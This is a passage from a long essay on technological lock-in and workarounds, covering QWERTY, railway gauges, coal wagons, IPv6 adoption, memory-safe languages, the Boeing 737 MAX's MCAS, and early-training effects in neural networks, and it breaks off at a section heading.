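Still, it is easy to imagine a better history in hindsight, and Liebowitz and Margolis are right to ask who could have brought it about and what it would have cost. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Arthur's examples fit this argument well, since chance decides the contest between R and S users without making either result clearly worse, and the identical users reach a poor result even though chance plays no part.

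His policy advice is also more cautious than his critics suggest. He wants governments to keep options open until people know more about them, rather than pick the winner. The rising subsidies in the table are one reason to keep them open, though he accepts that waiting disadvantages people who could use the technology now. Lock-in can also end when something outside the system changes. He gives the example of microwave transmission, which began to undermine the established regulation of American telephones in the 1950s, a process that eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

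### Dependence within a design

An early choice can become hard to reverse even when one company controls the whole system and has no other users to persuade. The more that later parts of a system depend on an element, the more a change to it is likely to disrupt, and so the harder it is to change. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, calls this generative entrenchment. He used the idea to explain why evolution tends to conserve features that appear early in an embryo's development, and extended it to technology and science.

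An improvement can stop being worthwhile as more parts come to depend on the element it changes. Suppose an engineer improves one element, and each part that depends on it has a 95 per cent chance of still working afterwards, independently of the others. With 10 dependent parts, there is a 60 per cent chance that nothing breaks. With 100, the chance is 0.6 per cent, and an average of five parts will need repair. Suppose also that the improvement is worth 20 units and each repair costs 5. The change is then worthwhile with 10 dependent parts, where expected repairs cost 2.5 units, but not with 100, where they cost 25.

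Engineers gain more by replacing a poor part than a good one, but the part's quality does not affect how much repair the parts that depend on it would need. A poor part can therefore survive because much has been built on it, while engineers replace a better part that little else uses. Early parts tend to be the most entrenched because people have had longer to build on them. But dependence matters more than age, and a late addition that every other part uses can be just as hard to change.

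Engineers can limit the problem by dividing a system into modules that affect each other only through defined connections. They can then rebuild the inside of a module freely, although the connections become entrenched. Entrenchment makes changes harder, but people will still make them if the fault is serious enough. De Havilland redesigned the Comet's pressurised cabin after the crashes, even though much of the aircraft depended on it.

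### How much early decisions determine

Engineers often say that design determines about 80 per cent of a product's cost, and some say the earliest stage determines most of that. In *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) tested a version of this claim on two drone programmes at one large aerospace company over seven years.

The programmes had 211 system-level requirements, such as how far a drone had to fly. Tan and colleagues used change requests, failure reports and design reviews to identify 58 cases in which a design missed a requirement. They traced each case to the activity where the mistaken decision arose, and two engineers repeated the classification to check it. Interviews with eight engineers and two programme managers produced similar findings. The most common source was the early work of setting requirements and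 estimating what each part of the drone could do, which accounted for about two-fifths of the cases.

Two milestones divide the stages before testing: concept freeze, when the team commits to an overall concept, and design freeze, when it finishes the detailed design. The expected cost of a stage is the cost of its planned activities plus that of the rework its mistakes are likely to cause.

| Stage | Planned activities | Activities with a fault | Rework per faulty activity | Share of expected cost |
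|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concept freeze | 17 | 10 (59%) | 13.0 | 33.5% |
| Concept freeze to design freeze | 75 | 21 (28%) | 7.4 | 52.7% |
| Design freeze to production go-ahead | 27 | 6 (22%) | 2.9 | 10.1% |
| After production go-ahead | 16 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.7% |

The work before concept freeze came to 17 planned activities and about 130 rework activities, out of a total of 438 for all stages. The two stages before design freeze together account for 86 per cent of the total, which Tan and colleagues take as support for the 80 per cent rule.

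That figure is less striking than it looks because the same two stages contained 92 of the 135 planned activities, so they would have accounted for 68 per cent of the cost even if nobody had made a mistake. The concept stage stands out more, with 13 per cent of the activities but 34 per cent of the expected cost. Each activity in that stage had almost three times the expected cost of one between concept freeze and design freeze. Early decisions had a disproportionate effect in these programmes, but two-thirds of the cost came from later stages.

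The study measures cost by counting activities, so it does not show how much money the company spent or how good the finished drones were. The rework figures for the later stages also differ between the paper's text and its cost table. The text traces only one fault to the stage after design freeze, where the table has six faulty activities. Using one instead of six would raise the 86 per cent to about 89, so this discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. A more serious limitation is that both programmes came from a single company, whose methods for setting requirements may have been unusually weak or strong.

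Early mistakes required so much rework partly because the team found them late. Only 15 of the 58 faults were found before design freeze. Testing revealed another 19, 13 of them only in the final flight tests, and the other 24 emerged in service. Tan and colleagues estimate that the team would have had much less rework if it had caught each mistake as soon as it was made. They also cite an earlier report from the manufacturer Ricoh, where correcting a design fault cost $35 during design and $690,000 once the product was in the field.

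Concept-stage faults that emerged in service caused less rework than those found in testing, because the company usually did not correct them. Instead, it revised the requirement, accepted that the drone did not meet the original one, and changed how people operated it.

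## What the historical cases of lock-in show

Economists can easily model a poor technology driving out a better one, but they have found it harder to identify real examples and have argued over a handful of cases for decades. For each case, it helps to ask whether the early choice was inferior, by how much, what kept it in place, and whether anyone reversed it.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes developed the QWERTY layout in 1873 for a typewriter he sold to the manufacturer E. Remington and Sons. Other early machines had different layouts. According to Puffert's summary of David's explanation, QWERTY won because schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had bought.

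David thought the same process later kept out a better layout, the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague introduced in the 1930s. He cited US Navy trials from the 1940s, in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and found it much weaker than its reputation. Lewin (2001), who largely sides with them, sets out their objections in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. The report left out part of the sample of QWERTY typists. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, probably helped run the trials, since he was then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies. In earlier comparisons, which Dvorak and his co-authors published in 1936, the two groups of students differed in age and ability, and there was no control group. In 1956 Earle Strong ran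 a more careful experiment for the US General Services Administration and found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak over giving them more training on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that Strong's study had faults too.

Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY are modest. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put it at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, estimated that QWERTY was about 10 per cent less efficient. If the new layout saved 2 per cent of typing time, someone who typed for four hours a day and needed 100 hours to retrain would recover those hours after 1,250 working days, or about five years. At 10 per cent, it would take about one year. Beginners would not need to retrain, but few would want a layout that they might not find on the next machine they used.

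The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to a better keyboard if one existed. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) calls this test circular because it assumes that markets would already have corrected any failure. Measuring the total loss from the original choice of QWERTY would require comparing the layouts on manual typewriters and on each later kind of machine, then adding up the differences.

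QWERTY may have been the better layout on the earliest typewriters. Their letters sat on metal arms, called typebars, which stood in a circle and swung up to strike the paper. Two neighbouring typebars were likely to jam if a typist used them in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), the economist Neil Kay worked out which letters were neighbours on an 1896 Remington and counted how often those pairs occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. He then repeated the count for other layouts on the same machine.

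| Layout | Pairs likely to jam | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

An alphabetical layout would have put the bars for O and W side by side, and those letters appear next to each other 4,396 times in the novel, in words such as "now" and "would". In QWERTY, neighbouring bars mostly carried letters that are seldom adjacent in English words, such as H and N.

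Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit. His counts are good evidence that the layout suited the machine, although no known document records why Sholes arranged the letters as he did. They are less useful for judging the Dvorak layout, which came some sixty years later and had a different purpose. Typewriter makers switched to another striking mechanism early in the twentieth century, so QWERTY looks like a sound choice that outlived its main advantage. Keeping it reduces typing efficiency by somewhere between nothing and about a tenth.

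How QWERTY won is still unsettled. Fewer jams may have attracted buyers, but that does not rule out David's account of the typing schools. Liebowitz and Margolis replied to David that makers of rival machines could have offered their own lessons. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that any maker did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

### Railway gauge

Stephenson based the gauge of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, on the 4-foot-8-inch gauge of his coal tramways. His only change was to add half an inch to give the wheels more room between the rails. Engineers in many countries copied this gauge. A rival team had planned to build the line at 5 feet 6 inches, and if that team had won the contract, the railway would almost surely have had a different gauge, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001).

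The narrow standard gauge seems to have done little harm. Puffert interviewed American railway engineers for *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000), and those who would prefer a broader gauge expected only a slight gain from it. Companies that tried broader gauges in the nineteenth century were often disappointed, partly because better locomotive designs soon removed much of the advantage. In 1872 the managers of Canada's Grand Trunk Railway concluded that their 5-foot-6-inch gauge had brought none of the technical benefits they had expected.

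Having several gauges cost much more. Six came into wide use in North America, and by the 1860s they divided the eastern half of the continent into nine regions. Some of the differences had trivial causes. The promoters of one Ohio railway reportedly liked the whistle of a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, so they bought it and built their track to its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. Later lines connected to theirs, and most of Ohio ended up with that gauge.

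In the 1850s, through freight lost a day at each break of gauge, where tracks of different widths met, while workers moved it from one train to another. Railways later used steam hoists to lift wagons onto wheels that fit the other gauge. Gross (2019) notes in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that these mismatched wagons had to travel slowly, damaged the track and could tip over on curves.

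Puffert's North American study measures the improvement by the share of the continent's railways that a train could reach from an average starting point without a break of gauge. That share rose from 18 per cent in 1865 to 42 per cent in 1870, 65 per cent in 1880 and 90 per cent in 1890. Growing traffic between regions, especially in grain, made the breaks more expensive. Some companies took over lines on both sides of a break and converted one of them. Two American railways paid much of the cost of laying a third rail along a Canadian line between them.

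The largest gauge conversion began on 31 May 1886, when railways across the American South stopped their trains and moved the rails on 13,000 miles of track within 36 hours. It cost only about $2 million, at an estimated $150 a mile for track and equipment. The companies could organise it partly because they already belonged to a cartel that fixed prices and shared traffic. Gross studied the cartel's records for 52 routes and found that freight moved from steamships to railways, mainly on routes of less than about 750 miles. Total shipments and prices did not change up to 1890, so the railways apparently kept the savings.

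Railways in the American South, the Grand Trunk Railway and several other networks had used broader gauges than Stephenson's. Converting them removed the costly breaks of gauge but also spread his narrower one.

Puffert tested how much such outcomes depend on chance by simulating 256 local railways that each chose between a broad and a narrow gauge. In one run, most of the network adopted the broad gauge. A tiny shift in preferences then changed one railway's choice, and the whole network eventually adopted the narrow gauge. Even when three-quarters of the railways preferred the narrow gauge, about 5 per cent of runs ended with every line using the broad one. The winning gauge is therefore uncertain evidence of what the builders wanted, and even less certain evidence of which gauge was better.

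Most of Spain's network still used the country's own broad gauge when Puffert wrote in 2001, and converting it would have cost an estimated $5 billion. The difference had mattered little until Spain's economy became closely tied to the rest of the European Union. Spain built its high-speed lines to Stephenson's gauge so that they could connect with France, which created a break of gauge inside the country. During routine maintenance on older lines, workers were installing sleepers that could take either gauge, to make later conversion cheaper.

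Most early builders did not foresee long-distance rail traffic, but at least one observer did. In January 1832 an unsigned article in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that the new lines would soon meet and that their different track gauges would cause endless delays. It suggested that two or three states could set a standard by law, but the people choosing the gauges did not act on the warning.

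### British coal wagons

Britain's railways carried coal in small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen called the wagons "silly little bobtailed carriages" and argued that the tracks, sidings and terminals built around them were holding back modernisation. Collieries owned many of the wagons. This arrangement had suited both the collieries and the railways in the mid-nineteenth century.

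Van Vleck defended Britain's small coal wagons in *Delivering coal by road and rail in Britain* (1997). A small wagon could bring a small load close to the customer and save on expensive road haulage. The wagons may have raised the cost of the rail journey while lowering the total cost of delivery.

Peter Scott disputed this in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) and in a longer article, *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (2001). According to Puffert, Scott found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Many wagons were also in poor condition, with outdated brakes and lubrication. Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have saved about 56 per cent of operating costs. The return to society would have been about 24 per cent a year on the investment.

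The railways could not have collected most of that return. The law required them to carry even outdated wagons at set rates or pay the wagons' owners substantial compensation. A railway would also have saved little until it had replaced a large share of the old wagons, because its sidings and working methods would still have had to suit those that remained.

Van Vleck estimated a smaller possible gain, mainly because she assumed that wagon ownership and regulations would stay the same. Her figure is therefore more relevant to what a railway could have gained under the existing rules, and Scott's to what Britain could have gained by changing the rules as well. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and replacement of the wagons soon followed. That timing supports Scott's explanation, although much else changed in Britain in those years.

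This is probably the best candidate for the kind of avoidable inefficiency that Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had documented. It would meet their definition only if the gains exceeded the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons, which Scott did not estimate.

### Reactors and video recorders

Most civilian nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design owed its lead to temporary circumstances. Engineers had adapted it from submarine reactors, and it went into civilian use quickly because the US government wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War. Each new reactor added to engineers' experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next one. Cowan thought there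 were good scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much.

That belief is very hard to test. Suppose the first reactor of the established design costs 100 units, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 per cent. The sixty-fourth would cost about 53. A rival design has been built only once, at a cost of 120. If its cost also fell by 10 per cent with each doubling, its sixty-fourth reactor would cost about 64, a fifth more than the established design's. If its cost fell by 15 per cent with each doubling, its sixty-fourth would cost about 45, which is 15 per cent less than the established design's. Nobody can observe how fast the rival's cost falls without building many more reactors of that design. Accidents, waste and changing safety rules would make a real comparison harder still.

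In 1999, David called light-water reactors "a 'sub'-optimal technology if there ever was one", but he did not estimate the loss. Cowan's more cautious claim is easier to defend. He plausibly explained why these reactors took an early lead and kept it, but the loss from choosing them remains unknown.

The contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s is a weaker example, because the losing format, Betamax, was probably not better. Arthur suggested that rental shops stocked more films for the more popular format, which attracted still more buyers to it, and that this might have defeated a system with better pictures. According to Puffert, the effect was real, but the rental market developed only after VHS had taken a strong lead. JVC had shared its format with several major manufacturers, and its cassettes played for longer. Early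 Betamax cassettes could not hold a full American football game. Growing adoption probably helped VHS to finally displace Betamax, but Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers.

### How writers choose their cases

These cases cannot show how often early choices become locked in, because they are not a random sample. Writers notice oddities that survive, such as a keyboard with no obvious order, and tend to forget those that were corrected. Suppose engineers made 1,000 poor choices and corrected 950 of them within twenty years. A historian who looked for examples among today's technologies would find only the other 50 and might wrongly conclude that poor choices usually last.

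David accepts part of this point. He wrote that keyboards and railway gauge are useful illustrations because they settled long ago and are still in use, but that most such arrangements are disrupted more often.

Selection can also hide lock-in. If nobody developed the better alternative, historians may have no reason to suspect a loss. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the most famous claims of lock-in and found them weak, but they learned little about less famous ones. In Puffert's account, they treat the lack of proven cases as a strong reason to doubt that markets get stuck with inferior products. David replies that when technologies have increasing returns, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best one to win, so those who say it did should have to prove it. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other, which matters a great deal because so few losses have been measured.

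Railway gauge comes closest to allowing a count of how often early choices last, because historians have recorded the abandoned gauges as well as the surviving ones. Puffert's North American study lists 44 occasions between 1830 and 1869 when builders brought a gauge to an area that had no neighbouring line of the same width, using Stephenson's gauge 25 times and another gauge 19 times. By the end of the century, almost all of those other gauges had gone. In Europe, the Netherlands, Baden, Russia and Spain all chose broad gauges in the late 1830s and 1840s. The Netherlands and Baden converted in the 1850s, but Russia and Spain did not, largely because their networks had grown before they had much rail traffic with their neighbours. Studying only Spain would therefore exaggerate how long such choices last.

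Even a complete list of railway gauges would cover only one technology, whose parts have to fit together unusually closely. It would be better to start with all the design choices engineers made at some date, before anyone knew which would last, and follow each one forward, but no such sample exists.

### Persistence and its cost

The table leaves out VHS, because its supposed inferiority is so doubtful.

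| Early choice | Likely loss | What kept it in place | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY layout | None to about 10% of typing efficiency | Typists' training | No |
| Stephenson's narrow gauge | Small | Connecting track and rolling stock | No |
| Several gauges in North America | Delay and handling at every break | Separate ownership, cost of conversion | Yes, mostly 1866–86 |
| Small British coal wagons | About 56% of operating costs (Scott) | Divided ownership, regulation | Yes, after nationalisation |
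| Light-water reactors | Unknown | Accumulated experience | No |

There is strong evidence that choices can outlast the conditions that produced them, sometimes by more than a century, but much weaker evidence that this persistence causes large losses. The only high estimate comes from Scott's work on coal wagons, and it depends on changing the wagons' ownership and regulation as well as the wagons themselves.

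People eventually removed the two faults in the table that were clearly expensive and kept the two that seem to have cost little. This is roughly what we would expect if they weighed the cost of each fault against the cost of correcting it. But even a large gain did not bring a quick correction unless someone could collect the gain and share out the expense. In North America that was often a company with lines on both sides of a break, or a cartel, and in Britain it was the state.

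Australia shows how expensive it can be when nobody is in that position. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded two neighbouring colonies to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then appointed a new chief engineer and changed to Stephenson's gauge. One of the neighbours, Victoria, had already ordered equipment and asked the British authorities to intervene, but they refused. According to Puffert, preventing the problem in 1853 would have cost between £15,000 and £20,000. By 1913 the estimate had reached £12.1 million, unadjusted for inflation, and the separate government railways kept disagreeing about how to split the bill. A standard-gauge network linking the state capitals was not complete until 1982.

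## How early faults are worked around instead of removed

Where railways of different gauges met, steam hoists kept freight moving without changes to the tracks. Old technologies tend to accumulate such workarounds, because when a fault is too expensive to remove, people can often make it tolerable for much less.

### When a workaround is the better choice

Suppose a fault costs its owner 50 units a year, and removing it would cost 200. A workaround would cost 20 to build and 3 a year to maintain, and would cut the fault's yearly cost from 50 to 5. Over ten years, doing nothing would cost 500, removing the fault would cost 200, and working around it would cost 100. Removal is cheapest only if the system stays in use for more than about 22 years.

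The workaround also weakens the case for removing the fault later, and a better workaround weakens it more. At the start, removal would have paid for itself in four years. Once the workaround is in place, removal saves only the remaining 8 units a year and takes 25 years to pay for itself.

In 1992 Ward Cunningham compared releasing imperfect code to borrowing money, because the team gains time now and pays interest later as extra work whenever someone changes that part of the program. Programmers now call this technical debt. Unlike a borrower who is told the interest rate in advance, a programmer can only guess how often anyone will need to change the code. If nobody ever does, the imperfections may never create extra work.

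The upkeep of workarounds tends to rise as they accumulate, because each one has to function alongside the others. Five workarounds form 10 pairs that might clash, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. If each workaround takes 1 unit of work a year to maintain, and each pair takes another 0.2 to check, the yearly total is 7 units for five workarounds, 19 for ten and 58 for twenty. Other parts of the system may also come to rely on a workaround, which then becomes entrenched itself.

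### Internet addresses

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), published in 1981, uses 32-bit addresses, which limits it to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. That was ample for a research network of a few hundred computers, but it is now less than one address per person.

The main workaround is network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A home router gives each device a private address that other households can reuse. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, attaches a port number, and records the private address and port number in a table. The reply comes back to that port, and the router uses the table to send it to the laptop.

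Network address translation works well when a device inside the home starts the conversation. A computer outside the home cannot easily start one, because the router has no table entry for where to send the message. Developers of games and video calling software therefore had to add their own workarounds, such as relay servers that both sides can contact.

Internet providers that ran short of IPv4 addresses added a second layer of address translation, called carrier-grade NAT, in which many customers share one public address. Each address has 65,536 port numbers, so about 65 customers could share it if each had 1,000. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), published by the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, notes that people who say IPv4 is working fine often overlook how much complexity its networks already depend on.

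Engineers published the first specification of IPv6, the replacement for IPv4, in 1995. Its 128-bit addresses allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, but a device that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Engineers had explored designs that would incorporate IPv4 unchanged, but none proved workable. A network that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep running IPv4 as well, or translate between the two, until nearly everyone else has switched.

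On 28 March 2026, 50.1 per cent of Google's traffic used IPv6, up from 46.33 per cent a year earlier, according to a summary of news reports in ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends*. At that pace, the rest would take about 13 more years to switch. APNIC, which weights its results by each country's estimated number of internet users, put the worldwide figure at 42 per cent in April. It suggests the true figure probably lies between its own and Google's.

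The network engineer Randy Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, called Google's figure unrepresentative. He pointed to an exchange in Seattle where networks pass traffic to one another, only about 10 per cent of it over IPv6. The Seattle figure probably understates ordinary use. A commenter on the APNIC article observed that large companies keep copies of popular videos inside providers' own networks, so an exchange may carry a video once even if thousands of customers watch it.

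It is hard to say how much of the delay in adopting IPv6 was caused by NAT. APNIC emphasises the money that established providers had already invested in IPv4, and notes that newer companies, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6. This is consistent with the idea that switching is much less urgent for providers that have a working IPv4 network and can use NAT to stretch its addresses. But NAT also kept the internet growing through decades when few people could have used IPv6, so some of the delay was worthwhile.

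### Memory-unsafe languages

Programmers wrote much of today's basic software in C, a language from the early 1970s, and its descendant C++. These languages do not automatically check that a program stays within the memory it has set aside. If a program reserves 16 bytes for a name and copies in one 20 bytes long, the last four overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If the overwritten data is the address of the next instruction to run, an attacker who chooses the new bytes can take control of the program. A program can also go on using memory after releasing it, when something else may be stored there.

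A study for the US Air Force described attacks related to these in 1972, according to Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*. In 1988 the Morris worm exploited a program that wrote past the end of its reserved memory. Engineers later added protections that interrupt an attack without preventing the original error:

- Non-executable memory, proposed for part of Linux's memory in 1997, stops the processor from running instructions that an attacker has stored among a program's data.
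- Canaries, from 1999, are secret values next to important addresses. If an overflow changes one, the program stops.
- Address randomisation, from 2001, moves code and data to unpredictable places, so an attacker does not know where to aim.

Researchers usually test such protections one at a time. For example, one memory manager designed to stop programs from misusing released memory slowed a standard set of tests by only 2.3 per cent but increased memory use by 61 per cent. Laramore and colleagues tested several newer protections in combination and compared the results with Rust, a language that prevents most of these errors by design. The protected C programs were slower than Rust in seven of nine tasks, with slowdowns of 1.5 to 4.5 times. One pair of protections was so incompatible that programs crashed as soon as they tried to allocate memory.

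The best workable combination of protections covered five of the six types of error compared. Those five accounted for 99.8 per cent of the recorded vulnerabilities, so the gap in coverage matters less than the overhead and incompatibilities. However, the experiment was small and ran on a single laptop. One of the protections also prevented 14 of the 33 C programs from compiling. All 14 divided their work among several processor cores, so the results may not apply to such programs.

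### Safe languages for new code only

Around 2019, the developers of Google's Android phone software began moving new work to memory-safe languages, including Rust, and left most of the old code in place. The table combines figures from Google (2022), *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
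|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

Memory-safety errors fell as a share of all vulnerabilities partly because other kinds increased. Judging from the figures, there were about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 150 in 2022. If that number had stayed at 70, memory-safety errors would still have made up 55 per cent of the total in 2022. The number of memory-safety errors is a better measure of the improvement than their share, and it fell by 84 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

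The number of vulnerabilities could fall while the old code remained because people keep finding and repairing faults in it. Google ran a simulation in which a vulnerability lasts 2.5 years on average. At that rate, if programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a year, about 250 will be present at any time. If they stop adding them and the search continues, only about 34 will be left after five years, even if nobody rewrites the old code. In Google's simulation, programmers moved to a safer language gradually, over ten years, and the amount of unsafe code kept growing for a time, but the number of vulnerabilities still fell.

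The calculation treats every fault as equally easy to find, so its estimate is too optimistic for rare ones such as OpenBSD's 27-year-old fault. Still, it explains why Google advises against rewriting everything. The effort does the most good in new and recently changed code, where faults are most common.

Google was also improving its testing tools and protections during these years, and in 2022 it acknowledged that the correlation did not prove the change of language was responsible. It still considered the change a major factor because other projects had adopted the same tools without a similar shift.

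By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which they fixed before release. Vander Stoep compares this rate of 0.2 per million lines with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code, a ratio of 5,000 to one. The exact ratio means little, because it depends on a single fault and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if developers had missed another 99 faults in the Rust code, its rate would still be one-fiftieth of the rate in the C and C++ code.

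That one fault also shows why the older protections are still useful. It was in a small part of the code where Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks. Android's memory manager places forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash before an attacker could exploit it.

The same approach can work where the old code can't realistically be rewritten soon. A phone's modem runs decades of accumulated software, much of it secret. Jacobs, in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, describes how Google replaced only the part that interprets replies from the domain name system (DNS), because it handles data from untrusted sources. The new code added about 371 kilobytes.

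### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. The aircraft sat low so that ground crews could load it without special equipment, and its slim engines fitted easily under the wings. Later engines saved fuel partly by using wider fans, which left less room under the wings. On the 737 MAX, Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward. When the nose was pointing steeply upwards, the engine casings produced extra lift that tended to push it up further.

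Boeing offset this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a false sensor reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to keep pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

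The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported on the committee's investigation in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed technical flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA.

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to offset an effect of the old airframe, but the airframe did not require the company to rely on one sensor or leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker that compared readings from two sensors. The company also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines, and a prominent new system might have made that training necessary.

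Certification also failed to catch the problem. The FAA had delegated some of its duties to Boeing employees, and it sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulations needed fixing.

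The age of the design did matter indirectly. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and Boeing could certify it by amending the existing certificate. Airlines already had trained 737 pilots, an investment like the one in typists who knew QWERTY. These advantages made modifying the 737 again more attractive than designing a new aircraft, and gave Boeing a reason to play down anything that made the MAX seem different.

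The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service from late 2020 with the same airframe and engines. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and switch off if they disagreed. The system would also act only once each time the angle became too steep, and never push harder than a pilot could counteract. The FAA also required simulator training. Boeing could evidently have offset the original imperfection more safely from the start, since these changes left the engines where they were.

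The second sensor makes wrong nose-down commands much rarer. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely steep reading on one flight in 100,000. In a fleet that makes a million flights a year, a system with one sensor would wrongly push the nose down about ten times a year. If two sensors must agree and they fail independently, it would do so about once in 10,000 years. A shared cause, such as ice, could make both fail together, so the real rate could be higher. The revised system would switch off on about 20 flights a year, but that would matter only if the aircraft also reached an unusually steep angle.

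### Stable and dangerous workarounds

The consequences of a workaround's failure are often a better guide to its danger than how crude it looks. If a home router stops translating addresses, the household loses its connection and notices at once. If an attacker gets past a stack canary, the program is no more exposed than it would be without one. The original MCAS could do more harm than the fault it offset, because a false sensor reading could make it push a properly flying aircraft towards the ground. The revised version switches off when its sensors disagree, which leaves the pilots with only the original fault.

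A workaround can also become less adequate as demands on it grow. Providers needed a second layer of address translation because the number of devices kept rising, and each larger engine on the 737 left less room under the wing. If a workaround needs frequent reinforcement, replacement may soon be cheaper. Android's developers reduced the demands on their older protections by adding less unsafe code, which left fewer new faults to contain.

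The people who operate or alter the system also need to know that the workaround exists and why. Bridge designers left out the stiffening that had protected suspension bridges because they had forgotten what it was for. The pilots of the first MAX to crash had not been told about MCAS, so they had little chance of recognising what was moving the tail.

A clean record is weak evidence that a workaround is safe, as it is with latent faults. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. Engineers can learn more by deliberately making the workaround fail, provided they act on the result. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic.

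## Whether later training undoes earlier training in neural networks

Further training to correct a fault in a neural network may remove the fault's cause or only work around it. Researchers have studied which happens both within single training runs, by degrading the data early on and then restoring it, and across the stages of a language model's training.

### Blurred pictures at the start of training

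*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports that neural networks show an effect similar to a critical period in biology, the early stage of life in which some damage becomes permanent. For example, a child with a cataract may never see clearly with the affected eye if surgery comes too late. Biologists generally attribute critical periods to chemical changes in the growing brain, but neural networks have no such chemistry.

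They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They trained the network on the blurred pictures for a chosen number of epochs (passes through all the training pictures), then on sharp pictures for another 160. For comparison, they trained a network on sharp pictures alone for 160 epochs.

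The network's final accuracy depended on how long the blur lasted. If it continued beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network made up to three times as many errors as one trained without blur. To separate the effect of timing from that of duration, Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs starting at different points in training. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while the network was still learning quickly. Blurring late in training did little or no harm.

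Some early changes had no lasting effect. A network first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels soon caught up once the researchers corrected the data. An upside-down picture has the same kinds of edges and textures as an upright one, so the layers that detect them remain useful. Shuffled labels mainly affect the last layer, which assigns a name to what the network has detected.

Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because the network wrongly learned from the blurred pictures that objects have no fine detail.

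### Information in the weights

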